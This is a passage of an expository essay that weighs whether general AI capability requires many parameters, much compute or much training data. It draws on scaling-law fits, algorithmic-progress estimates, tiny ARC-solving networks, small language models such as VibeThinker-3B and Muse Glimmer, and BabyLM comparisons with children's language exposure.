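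The roboticist Hans Moravec took nearly the opposite view to McCarthy's. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's capacity in the 2020s. This pattern could mean that capable programs need powerful computers to run, or only that researchers need powerful computers to discover them.

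Nobody has demonstrated a generally capable program for a 286, a 1995 home computer or any machine from the 1970s. This is only weak evidence that none exists, but it means that no example supports McCarthy's and Yudkowsky's claims. Mathematics may not settle the question either. McCarthy notes that no general procedure can prove that a program is the shortest, or nearly the shortest, one that generates a given object. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements have no proof, limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms that are more than moderately complex. Even if someone built a small generally capable system, it might be impossible to prove that no smaller one could exist.

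## Whether only present deep learning methods need scale

A more modest claim is that the kind of system companies build today needs scale to reach general intelligence. Such a system is a neural network that learns from a large amount of data by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters step by step. Experiments can test this claim because it doesn't cover methods nobody has invented.

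### The lowest error a small model can reach

The most useful measurements come from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Its researchers trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted one formula to their losses:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

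- E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

With unlimited text the last term disappears, but the parameter term stays. For 3 billion parameters it is

406.4 ÷ (3 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.24,

and for a trillion parameters it is about 0.03. The smaller model's loss therefore cannot fall below about 1.93, while the larger model's could approach 1.72. With that difference, the larger model would give the token that actually comes next about 23% more probability on a typical prediction. Halving the parameter term takes between seven and eight times as many parameters.

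Some of the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2085 ÷ D^0.366

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β enough to inflate the data term by about 13%. The original constants also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while both the new constants and DeepMind's other two methods gave 20.

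The corrections mainly affect E and the data term. With the new constants, the parameter term is still 0.24 for 3 billion parameters and 0.03 for a trillion. The constants in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which come from a different collection of web text, give the same two figures. The figure for a trillion parameters is less certain, because the largest DeepMind model used in the fit had about 16 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's forecasts become less accurate the further they go beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

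Some small models are already close to the lowest loss their size allows. Hugging Face trained its 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,700 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers go this far past the ratio of 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run. By the corrected formula, the data term for that model is about 0.04, so more text of the same kind could hardly improve its predictions.

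### Why this is not a floor on general ability

Deriving a minimum size for general intelligence from this floor would require knowing how low the loss must be. If general capability required a loss within 0.1 of E, a model would need at least about 40 billion parameters. If 0.3 were close enough, it would need fewer than 2 billion. Nobody knows the right figure, and there may not be one, because models with the same average loss can have quite different abilities.

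The corrected formula covers only the text-prediction stage, and developers can improve a model's reasoning a great deal in later training. For GPT-3's size and training data, the formula gives a loss about 0.19 above E, which is lower than any 3-billion-parameter model could reach. Yet VibeThinker-3B solves competition mathematics far beyond GPT-3's ability.

Another reason is that part of the loss comes from rare facts. A model that has never stored the year in which a small museum opened will predict that year badly, however well it reasons. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how much such knowledge depends on size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy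 rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters.

Part of this relationship comes from how Li chose his questions. He dropped any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which probably makes the link between size and knowledge look tighter than it is. But there is a theoretical reason to expect such a link. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking out one year from 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, so a 3-billion-parameter model could hold at most about 0.7 to 1.3 billion such facts, even if it stored nothing else.

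A person can be generally intelligent without knowing when thousands of obscure museums opened, and a system could look up those dates. If rare facts like these explained the whole gap of 0.21 between the two model sizes, the floor would matter little for general ability. But researchers have not measured how much of the gap rare facts explain. If Gwern is right that the last bits are the deepest, some of the gap would come from difficult reasoning.

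### How quickly the required size has fallen

The Chinchilla formula describes models built in one way in 2022. Developers have since improved their data, network designs and training, so a smaller model can now match an older, larger one on many tests. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured the trend with a quantity they call capability density:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

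A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on a trillion tokens, would need to get the same test scores. Dividing this by the model's actual parameter count gives its density, so a 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. Researchers compared 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. One model with 2.4 billion parameters matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier. In the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, the doubling time is about 3.5 months.

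This rate cannot continue for long. Over three years it would reduce the required size by a factor of more than 1,200, so a model with about 56 million parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li illustrates the law with a 2026 model that has 7 billion parameters and matches a 2023 model with 70 billion, which is only a tenfold reduction in three years, or a doubling of density about every 11 months.

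The density figures depend on the tests and the reference model, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can also raise a model's density by training it on far more than a trillion tokens, so a fall in the number of parameters needed does not imply an equal fall in training compute. The law also does not apply to every ability. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found that accuracy in recalling obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law would have implied a rise of 1.29 points a month.

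*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, many of them at Epoch AI, analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Genewein's more recent range of 3 to 6 times a year is also wide. Such estimates are indirect, because researchers credit better algorithms with whatever improvement greater compute does not explain.

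### Whether small training runs have become cheaper too

Ho's group estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. If the gain applied at every scale, somebody with a small budget would have benefited as much as a large company. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements from a small modern network and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

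Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the change to the transformer design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixtures of experts brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

The group then looked for improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The main one was the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Transformers not only had a lower loss, but their loss also fell faster as compute increased. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as C^(−a) with the old design and as C^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. The compute saved by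 switching then grows as

C^(1 − a/b).

For example, if a/b is 0.75, every hundredfold increase in compute roughly triples the saving. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360 times since 2012. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data contributes 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think the gain could be as low as 20 times. That is less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years, with the number of components on a chip doubling every two years.

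The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The result depends on how well the group tuned its LSTMs, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. The result also conflicts with the conclusion of Ho's group that changes in scaling exponents had contributed very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes in its main estimate that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, though it acknowledges that they might grow with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as proven, which seems premature.

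If Gundlach's group is right, there is less reason than the headline figures suggest to hope that better algorithms will soon let people train powerful AI on a home computer. Past gains went mainly to developers who could afford large training runs. The group adds that small developers may also overlook important inventions, because a method that excels at large scale can look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, in a small test.

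However, a small model can have a large training run. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP in under two minutes, whereas Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is some 15 times the 2023 reference scale, so the model benefited fully from improvements that work best in large runs. The finding is therefore better evidence that creating a capable model takes a lot of compute than that the model needs many parameters. It also covers only the algorithms that researchers have found so far. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that even if gains grow with scale, developers with small budgets would catch up in the long run, as long as some progress reaches the whole field.

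### Very small networks on ARC puzzles

In 2025, two networks seemed to show that a different method could work without scale. Both learn by gradient descent, but from about a thousand examples instead of trillions of tokens. Their best-known results are on ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

The first, from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced it as an alternative to models that reason in words. Its design, loosely inspired by the brain, combines a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. The network produces an answer and feeds its result back into itself to improve the answer, up to 16 times.

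*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It stores the question, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The Sudoku version revises its notes six times and then its answer once, and it repeats this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds. After training on only 1,000 puzzles, it solved 87% of 423,000 difficult test puzzles. A version with twice as many parameters and about the same depth of computation solved only 79.5%, probably because it fitted the few training puzzles too closely.

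The table compares the two with some large models of the time. It also includes CompressARC, a 76,000-parameter network described in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and scores from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the harder second version of the test.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, as first reported | 27 million | 41% | 5% |
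| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, on hidden puzzles | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | not given |
| OpenAI's o3 (medium setting) | undisclosed | 53% | 3% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high setting) | undisclosed | 34.5% | 3% |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of puzzles. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so only the Tiny Recursive Model's 8% counts as a sign of progress on that benchmark. Large models have also improved a great deal since 2025. Still, these are remarkable results for networks this small.

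The hidden-puzzle scores come from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Replacing the brain-inspired design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points. Repeated refinement mattered much more. A single round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refining answers during training, since a network trained that way did much better even with only one pass at test time.

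The network's developers originally trained it on 960 tasks, including the example pairs, but not the answers, from the 400 test tasks. When ARC Prize trained it on those example pairs alone, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% originally. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting the particular puzzles it would be tested on. CompressARC goes further and trains a new network on each puzzle.

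When it answers a puzzle, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned the rule for that code during training, so it cannot be used on a puzzle whose code was not in its training data. The Tiny Recursive Model also relies on puzzle codes, as *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) discusses. Each new set of puzzles requires another training run.

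The training program and the network can fairly be described as a single learner, and together they do pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. But people supplied much of the knowledge. The training program makes hundreds of variants of every puzzle by rotating and flipping the grids and swapping colours, because its designers knew that these changes usually leave the underlying rule intact. Nobody has a similar list of changes for writing a contract or diagnosing an illness.

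The method also uses more computation than its parameter count suggests. Training the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on 100 hidden puzzles and answering them took over nine hours and cost $148.50. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such networks run the same layers many times, and that on ARC they answer many altered versions of each puzzle and choose the final answer by vote.

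These networks refute the claim that solving a large share of ARC-AGI-1 takes billions of parameters, but not the claim that general capability needs scale, because each network performs only one kind of task. A better test would be whether a network of similar size can read a new puzzle's examples and solve it without further training. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that an earlier version could learn from examples this way when trained on larger sets of ARC-like puzzles, but ARC Prize did not try to reproduce the result.

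## What small language models can and cannot do

Unlike the tiny networks that solve ARC puzzles, a small language model can attempt almost any question, so it is a better test of whether general capability requires many parameters. The best-known recent example is a 3-billion-parameter model that Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, released in June 2026. According to its technical report, *VibeThinker-3B*, it does about as well in competition mathematics as models more than 200 times its size.

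### How VibeThinker-3B learned

Weibo's researchers did not start from scratch. They took Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, left its design unchanged and trained it further in five stages:

1. They collected problems with checkable answers, rewrote them to make new ones, and had stronger models write several solutions to each. After discarding solutions that failed the checks, they trained the model to imitate the rest.
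2. They repeated this with hard problems only. Each solution had to be at least 5,000 tokens long, and Weibo's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had to fail the problem at least three quarters of the time.
3. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics, then programming, then science.
4. They saved a copy of the model after each of those three subjects, collected correct solutions from the copies, and trained a single model on them. They favoured solutions that this model did not already consider likely.
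5. They used reinforcement learning again to improve how well the model follows instructions.

The reinforcement learning in the third stage concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The model attempts each problem several times, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. If p is 0 or 1, every attempt earns the same reward, so training has nothing to strengthen. Each problem therefore gets a weight of

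w = e^(−γD),

where D measures how far p is from ½ and γ is a positive constant. Problems that the model solves half the time count most.

When the researchers cut answers short early in this stage, the model's reasoning got worse and never fully recovered, so they allowed answers of up to 64,000 tokens from the start. Later they shifted a little of the reward from long correct answers to short correct ones, to reduce wasted tokens.

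The published results do not show which stage of VibeThinker-3B's training mattered most. Sebastian Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that Weibo did not test the effect of removing each stage or disclose the total computing time.

### Scores in mathematics, programming and science

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with two other small models and three large ones. AIME is an American school mathematics competition. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

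| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 5.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
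| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has the same number of parameters as VibeThinker-3B but scores less than half as high on AIME. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model does in competition mathematics.

AIME has become so easy that it no longer separates good models. It has 30 problems a year, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem. Meta's 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, scored 94.7 according to Meta's own figures, which are listed in Qubrid's *Muse Glimmer Benchmarks*. When models with 3 billion, 30 billion and a trillion parameters all score about 94, the test can't show which is best at mathematics. On the harder IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B scores about 5 points below Kimi K2.5. VibeThinker-3B's researchers did not report a score on anything like the research-level problems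 that the best models of late 2026 can solve.

Weibo attributes VibeThinker-3B's weakness on GPQA-Diamond mainly to the limited knowledge that 3 billion parameters can hold. That is probably part of the explanation, but Qwen3.5-4B scores 6 points higher with only a third more parameters. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, also in Weibo's comparison, has 14 billion parameters and scores 81.9, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2. Some of VibeThinker-3B's deficit may therefore come from its specialised training. Its results on OJBench are harder to explain by limited knowledge, because it trails the three large models by 10 to 20 points on programming problems that have checkable solutions and need few obscure facts.

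### How far to trust the scores

All of VibeThinker-3B's scores come from its developers. They averaged 64 runs on most of the mathematics tests, which removes much of the random variation, but they took other models' scores from other reports and public leaderboards. Raschka notes that the models were not all tested with the same software. A difference of a point or two is therefore not evidence that one model is better than another.

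Contamination could matter more. If test problems or close copies are in the training data, a model can remember answers instead of working them out. *MathArena*, which tests models on new competition problems as soon as they come out, found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. The AIME 2026 problems were public before Weibo released its model. Weibo's researchers removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, but this method can miss a test problem that has been reworded, and their training data included a great many reworded problems.

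Their best reply is a test on LeetCode, a website that runs programming contests. They used eight contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, each with four problems, and had the model write four programs for every problem. Of the 128 programs, 123 passed all the hidden tests on the first submission. *Tiny AI Model Humiliates Major Rivals From Google, OpenAI, Claude*, published by ProPakistani, points out that the contests probably took place after the training data was complete. Four of the five failures came from one contest in which ten of the fourteen models did as badly or worse, so a single hard problem may explain them.

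This is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B can solve new problems, but weaker evidence that it programs better than large models. Its 96.1% on LeetCode beat the 86.7% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the 76.6% of GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. But the rivals' results apparently came from a public leaderboard, and those models may have had less room to reason. On OJBench, GLM-5 scored 55.0 and VibeThinker-3B 38.6.

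Independent evidence comes mostly from informal user reports, which conflict. In *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, the user codingquark-personal gave the model hard programming problems of the kind it had trained on and found it exceptionally good. In *I tested this model*, another user asked it to write linear algebra routines from research papers and called the result a disaster compared with Qwen3.5-4B. This user suspected that Weibo had "benchmaxed" the model, or trained it for the tests. The developers called the criticism fair and replied that they had concentrated on competitive programming. A single user's trial is weak evidence, but both reports are consistent with a model that is strong within a narrow range.

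The scores may all be accurate, but the best ones come from tasks whose answers a program can check. A competition problem also includes all the information needed to solve it, while an employee usually has to find out what the problem is. VibeThinker-3B can do little of that because its developers did not train it to use tools such as a search engine. They confirmed in *A masterpiece* that they had not tested it on such work either, though they thought others could cheaply train it to use tools.

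### Fewer parameters, more computation

VibeThinker-3B's AIME score rises from 94.3 to 97.1 with a procedure that makes 32 attempts at every problem. From each attempt, the model extracts five claims on which the answer depends, and then checks them itself. The attempt gets a weight of

(share of the five claims that pass)⁵.

If all five pass, the weight is 1. One failure reduces it to 0.33, and two reduce it to 0.08. The procedure adds up the weights for each answer and chooses the one with the highest total.

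Suppose each attempt takes 40,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the 32 attempts take

32 × 40,000 × 2 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

A model with 32 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K2, would take 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one attempt of the same length. The small model therefore uses three times as much inference compute as the large one before it checks any claims.

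Given the dimensions Raschka lists for VibeThinker-3B, relating each token to the earlier ones would roughly double the small model's compute at this length, though it would also raise the large model's.

Longer attempts also take more memory, because a language model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token while it writes. Raschka's dimensions imply about 37 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, or 1.5 GB for an attempt of 40,000 tokens. Running all 32 attempts at once would take 47 GB, nearly eight times as much as the model's parameters. A home computer could still do the work by running a few attempts at a time, but it could never hold a trillion-parameter model in memory, so a small model is much easier to own even when it isn't cheaper to run.

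The extra attempts help far more in some subjects than in others. They cut VibeThinker-3B's error rate by about half on AIME 2026, from 5.7% to 2.9%, but by less than a tenth on GPQA-Diamond, from 29.8% to 27.1%. Repetition works when a model sometimes finds the right answer and can recognise it, but it can't supply a fact the model never stored. On IMO-AnswerBench, 32 attempts bring VibeThinker-3B to 80.6, still slightly below Kimi K2.5's 81.8. If the large model needs only one attempt of similar length for that score, it is more accurate and uses less computation.

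Other small models show the same trade. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has several settings for how long it reasons. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a listing by a company that tests models independently, its score on a general scale rises with each setting:

| Reasoning setting of Qwen3.8 27B | Progress Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 17.6 |
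| Low | 283 | 23.8 |
| Medium | 290 | 27.8 |
| Highest | 303 | 35.5 |

The model has the same 27 billion parameters in all four rows. The low setting provides half of the gain, and the last 13 points take almost eight more minutes per task. For an earlier model in the series, Qwen3.5 27B, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that turning reasoning on quadrupled the number of tokens and raised the score from 37 to 42.

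A model's design can also substitute computation for parameters. The AI company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026 as a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers more than once. Each pass adds computation without adding parameters, as in the recursive networks for ARC puzzles. Artificial Analysis ranks Inkling 2 Mini among the best models for its number of active parameters. This comparison favors looped models, because they do more computation per parameter on each token than ordinary models do.

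### Small models on a general index

Muse Glimmer is a better test of broad ability than VibeThinker-3B because Meta built it for general use and Artificial Analysis tested it independently. Its 30 billion parameters are all active, and at 4 bits each they take up about 18 GB, which fits on a powerful laptop. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of the index with 63 in August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The other scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), published four days later.

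| Model | Parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | undisclosed | 63 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | undisclosed | 57 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 36 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 30 |

Muse Glimmer nearly equalled a model released earlier the same year with 33 times as many parameters, and Qwen3.6 27B did slightly better than both. All three were at least 25 points behind the leader. Size may explain much of that gap, but the table can't show how much, because Anthropic and Meta do not disclose the size of their best models and also train them differently.

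The gap may have changed since August. On the Progress Index in November, Qwen3.8 27B was 36 points ahead of Muse Glimmer, and K2 Horizon 7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, was 4 points behind it. That listing covers only small models, so it doesn't show how much the leading models had improved since August.

Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 in October, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that this version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Muse Glimmer scores 6 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* listing, while Inkling 2 Mini scores 20. The model's score fell between August and November because the tests became harder, not because the model got worse.

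Muse Glimmer also fell relative to similar models. In August it ranked fifth of 140 in its class, but its score of 6 is half the current median for small open-weight models. Most of version 5 uses private questions, which developers cannot prepare for, so the fall could mean that some of Muse Glimmer's earlier score came from familiarity with public tests. It could also reflect a change in the mix of tasks or in the models it was compared with.

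### Facts, long tasks and robustness

An overall score can hide large weaknesses. When Thinking Machines released Inkling Small, a model with 276 billion parameters, its overall score was only one point below that of a sibling more than three times its size. But it trailed the larger model on factual knowledge and on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

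Models from different companies differ in training as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Ministral 3* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The French company Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters by repeatedly cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model, and trained each to match the original's output probabilities. It then ran the same tests on all of them. The scores below are for the models before any training in conversation or reasoning. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, MATH has competition problems, MBPP has short programming tasks, and MathVista has mathematical questions about images.

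| Test | 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

The three smaller models beat their parent on MATH, presumably because of their extra training, so they are best compared with each other. From 14 billion parameters to 3 billion, the score falls by 11% on MATH and by 21% on TriviaQA, which supports the view that shrinking a model reduces its factual knowledge more than its mathematical ability. But shrinking also affects more than factual knowledge, because the score falls by 47% on MathVista, which does not mainly test general knowledge. All three models use the same component to process images, so this loss must come from the language model or its connection to that component.

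A model that stores few facts can still avoid giving wrong answers by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis measures a model's hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one. The rate was 82% for Muse Glimmer and 49% for Qwen3.6 27B, though the two had similar accuracy. Since Qwen3.6 27B is slightly smaller, Muse Glimmer's size can't be the reason for its higher rate. Better training could probably make Muse Glimmer decline to answer more often, even if it could not store more facts.

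Results on long tasks are also mixed. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, reports that Meta promoted the model for completing whole tasks and using tools reliably. Artificial Analysis found that it used tools well in a simulated bank but did poorly on realistic office work, where its Elo rating was 953, below the human baseline of 1,000. Qwen3.6 27B was rated 1,141, which under the usual Elo formula means that its work would win about 75% of comparisons with Muse Glimmer's. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, was rated 1,004. A model with 27 billion parameters can therefore do better on such tasks than a much larger one, though the tasks are still much shorter than most jobs.

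Very small models also seem more fragile. When Mistral trained its 3-billion-parameter model to reason by ordinary imitation, the model became long-winded, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing. Mistral reduced the problem by training the model on a larger model's output probabilities. Similarly, someone who tried to teach VibeThinker-3B to use tools reported that the retrained model was prone to overthinking. These are only two cases, but both suggest that a very small model can easily lose its good behaviour when it is trained for new work.

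### Which necessity claims fail

VibeThinker-3B shows that a model can solve nine tenths of AIME problems with fewer than 10 billion parameters, unless contamination inflated its score by several points. Its LeetCode results make it unlikely that its performance would collapse completely on new problems. In independent tests, Qwen3.6 27B matches Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of tasks with 27 billion parameters, so matching it does not require hundreds of billions.

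None of these small models is generally capable, so they don't refute the claim that general capability takes at least 100 billion parameters. Their failures support that claim only weakly, and some clearly have causes other than size, since models of nearly the same size differ widely in how often they hallucinate and how well they do office work.

The case for a minimum size is still strongest for facts that a system has to remember because it cannot look them up. Mistral's models score steadily lower on TriviaQA as they get smaller, and 32 attempts barely raise VibeThinker-3B's score on GPQA-Diamond.

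None of these results refutes the claim that general machine intelligence requires large amounts of compute. VibeThinker-3B got its highest scores by using more inference compute than a much larger model might need for one attempt. Like any distilled model, it also doesn't show how much compute it takes to create such a system.

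## How much training data general ability requires

A model with few parameters can still be trained on a lot of data. Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly three quarters as many tokens as Kimi K2, so its test scores can be evidence against the claim that general ability requires many parameters, but not against the claim that it requires a lot of training data.

The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for the loss added by limited parameters and by limited text. With the corrected constants, the text term is 2085 ÷ D^0.366, where D is the number of training tokens. For 100 million words, or about 143 million tokens, this is 2.2, compared with 0.03 for Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. Adding parameters would not reduce the 2.2, which is nine times the loss added by having only 3 billion parameters. The figure is rough, because most of DeepMind's runs used far more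 text and the formula assumes that a model reads each passage once. Still, 100 million words looks like far too little for a neural network, though it is about what a person gets while growing up.

### How much language a child takes in

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give a range of 2 to 7 million words a year. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, based on a 1995 study by Hart and Risley. If the daily rates stay constant, the totals are:

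| Estimate | Words a year | Words by age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 a day | 4.7 million | 57 million |
| 2 to 7 million a year | 2–7 million | 24–84 million |
| 30,000 a day | 11 million | 131 million |

Including reading doesn't change the comparison much. Half an hour a day at 150 words a minute adds 1.6 million words a year. Even an adult who read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would take fifty years to read 550 million words.

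Kimi K2 was trained on the equivalent of about 11 trillion words, roughly 110,000 times the 100 million a child hears. At 30,000 words a day, a child would need about a million years to hear that many. Published ratios vary with the model. Warstadt's group puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, which fits models trained on 100 billion to a trillion words. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, put it at five to six orders of magnitude, but a gap of six would require a model trained on 100 trillion words.

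### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has tested how much a language model can learn from a human amount of text. Entrants train on at most 10 million words in the Strict-Small track and 100 million in the Strict track. They can use the organisers' collection of conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, or assemble their own. Since 2025, a model may go through its text at most ten times.

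The main tests are:

- BLiMP, in which the model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- EWoK, which tests elementary knowledge of the world by asking which statement fits a situation.
- Entity Tracking, which asks what is in a box after a series of moves.
- (Super)GLUE, a set of reading and inference tasks for which the model gets extra training.

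Other measures compare models with people, for example in the order in which they learn words.

GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024. It learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Shifting the second kind of prediction by one position lets a single network do both. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 86.1% on BLiMP, 2.5 points below people, and 58.4% on EWoK, where guessing gives 50%. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 81.2% on BLiMP and 54.6% on EWoK.

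In 2025 the best Strict entry on the language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. It averaged 58.4 on those tasks, below the 63.0 of a GPT-BERT model that the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The Strict-Small winner more often hid the tokens that were hardest for it to predict. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens, but that entries still trailed it on (Super)GLUE.

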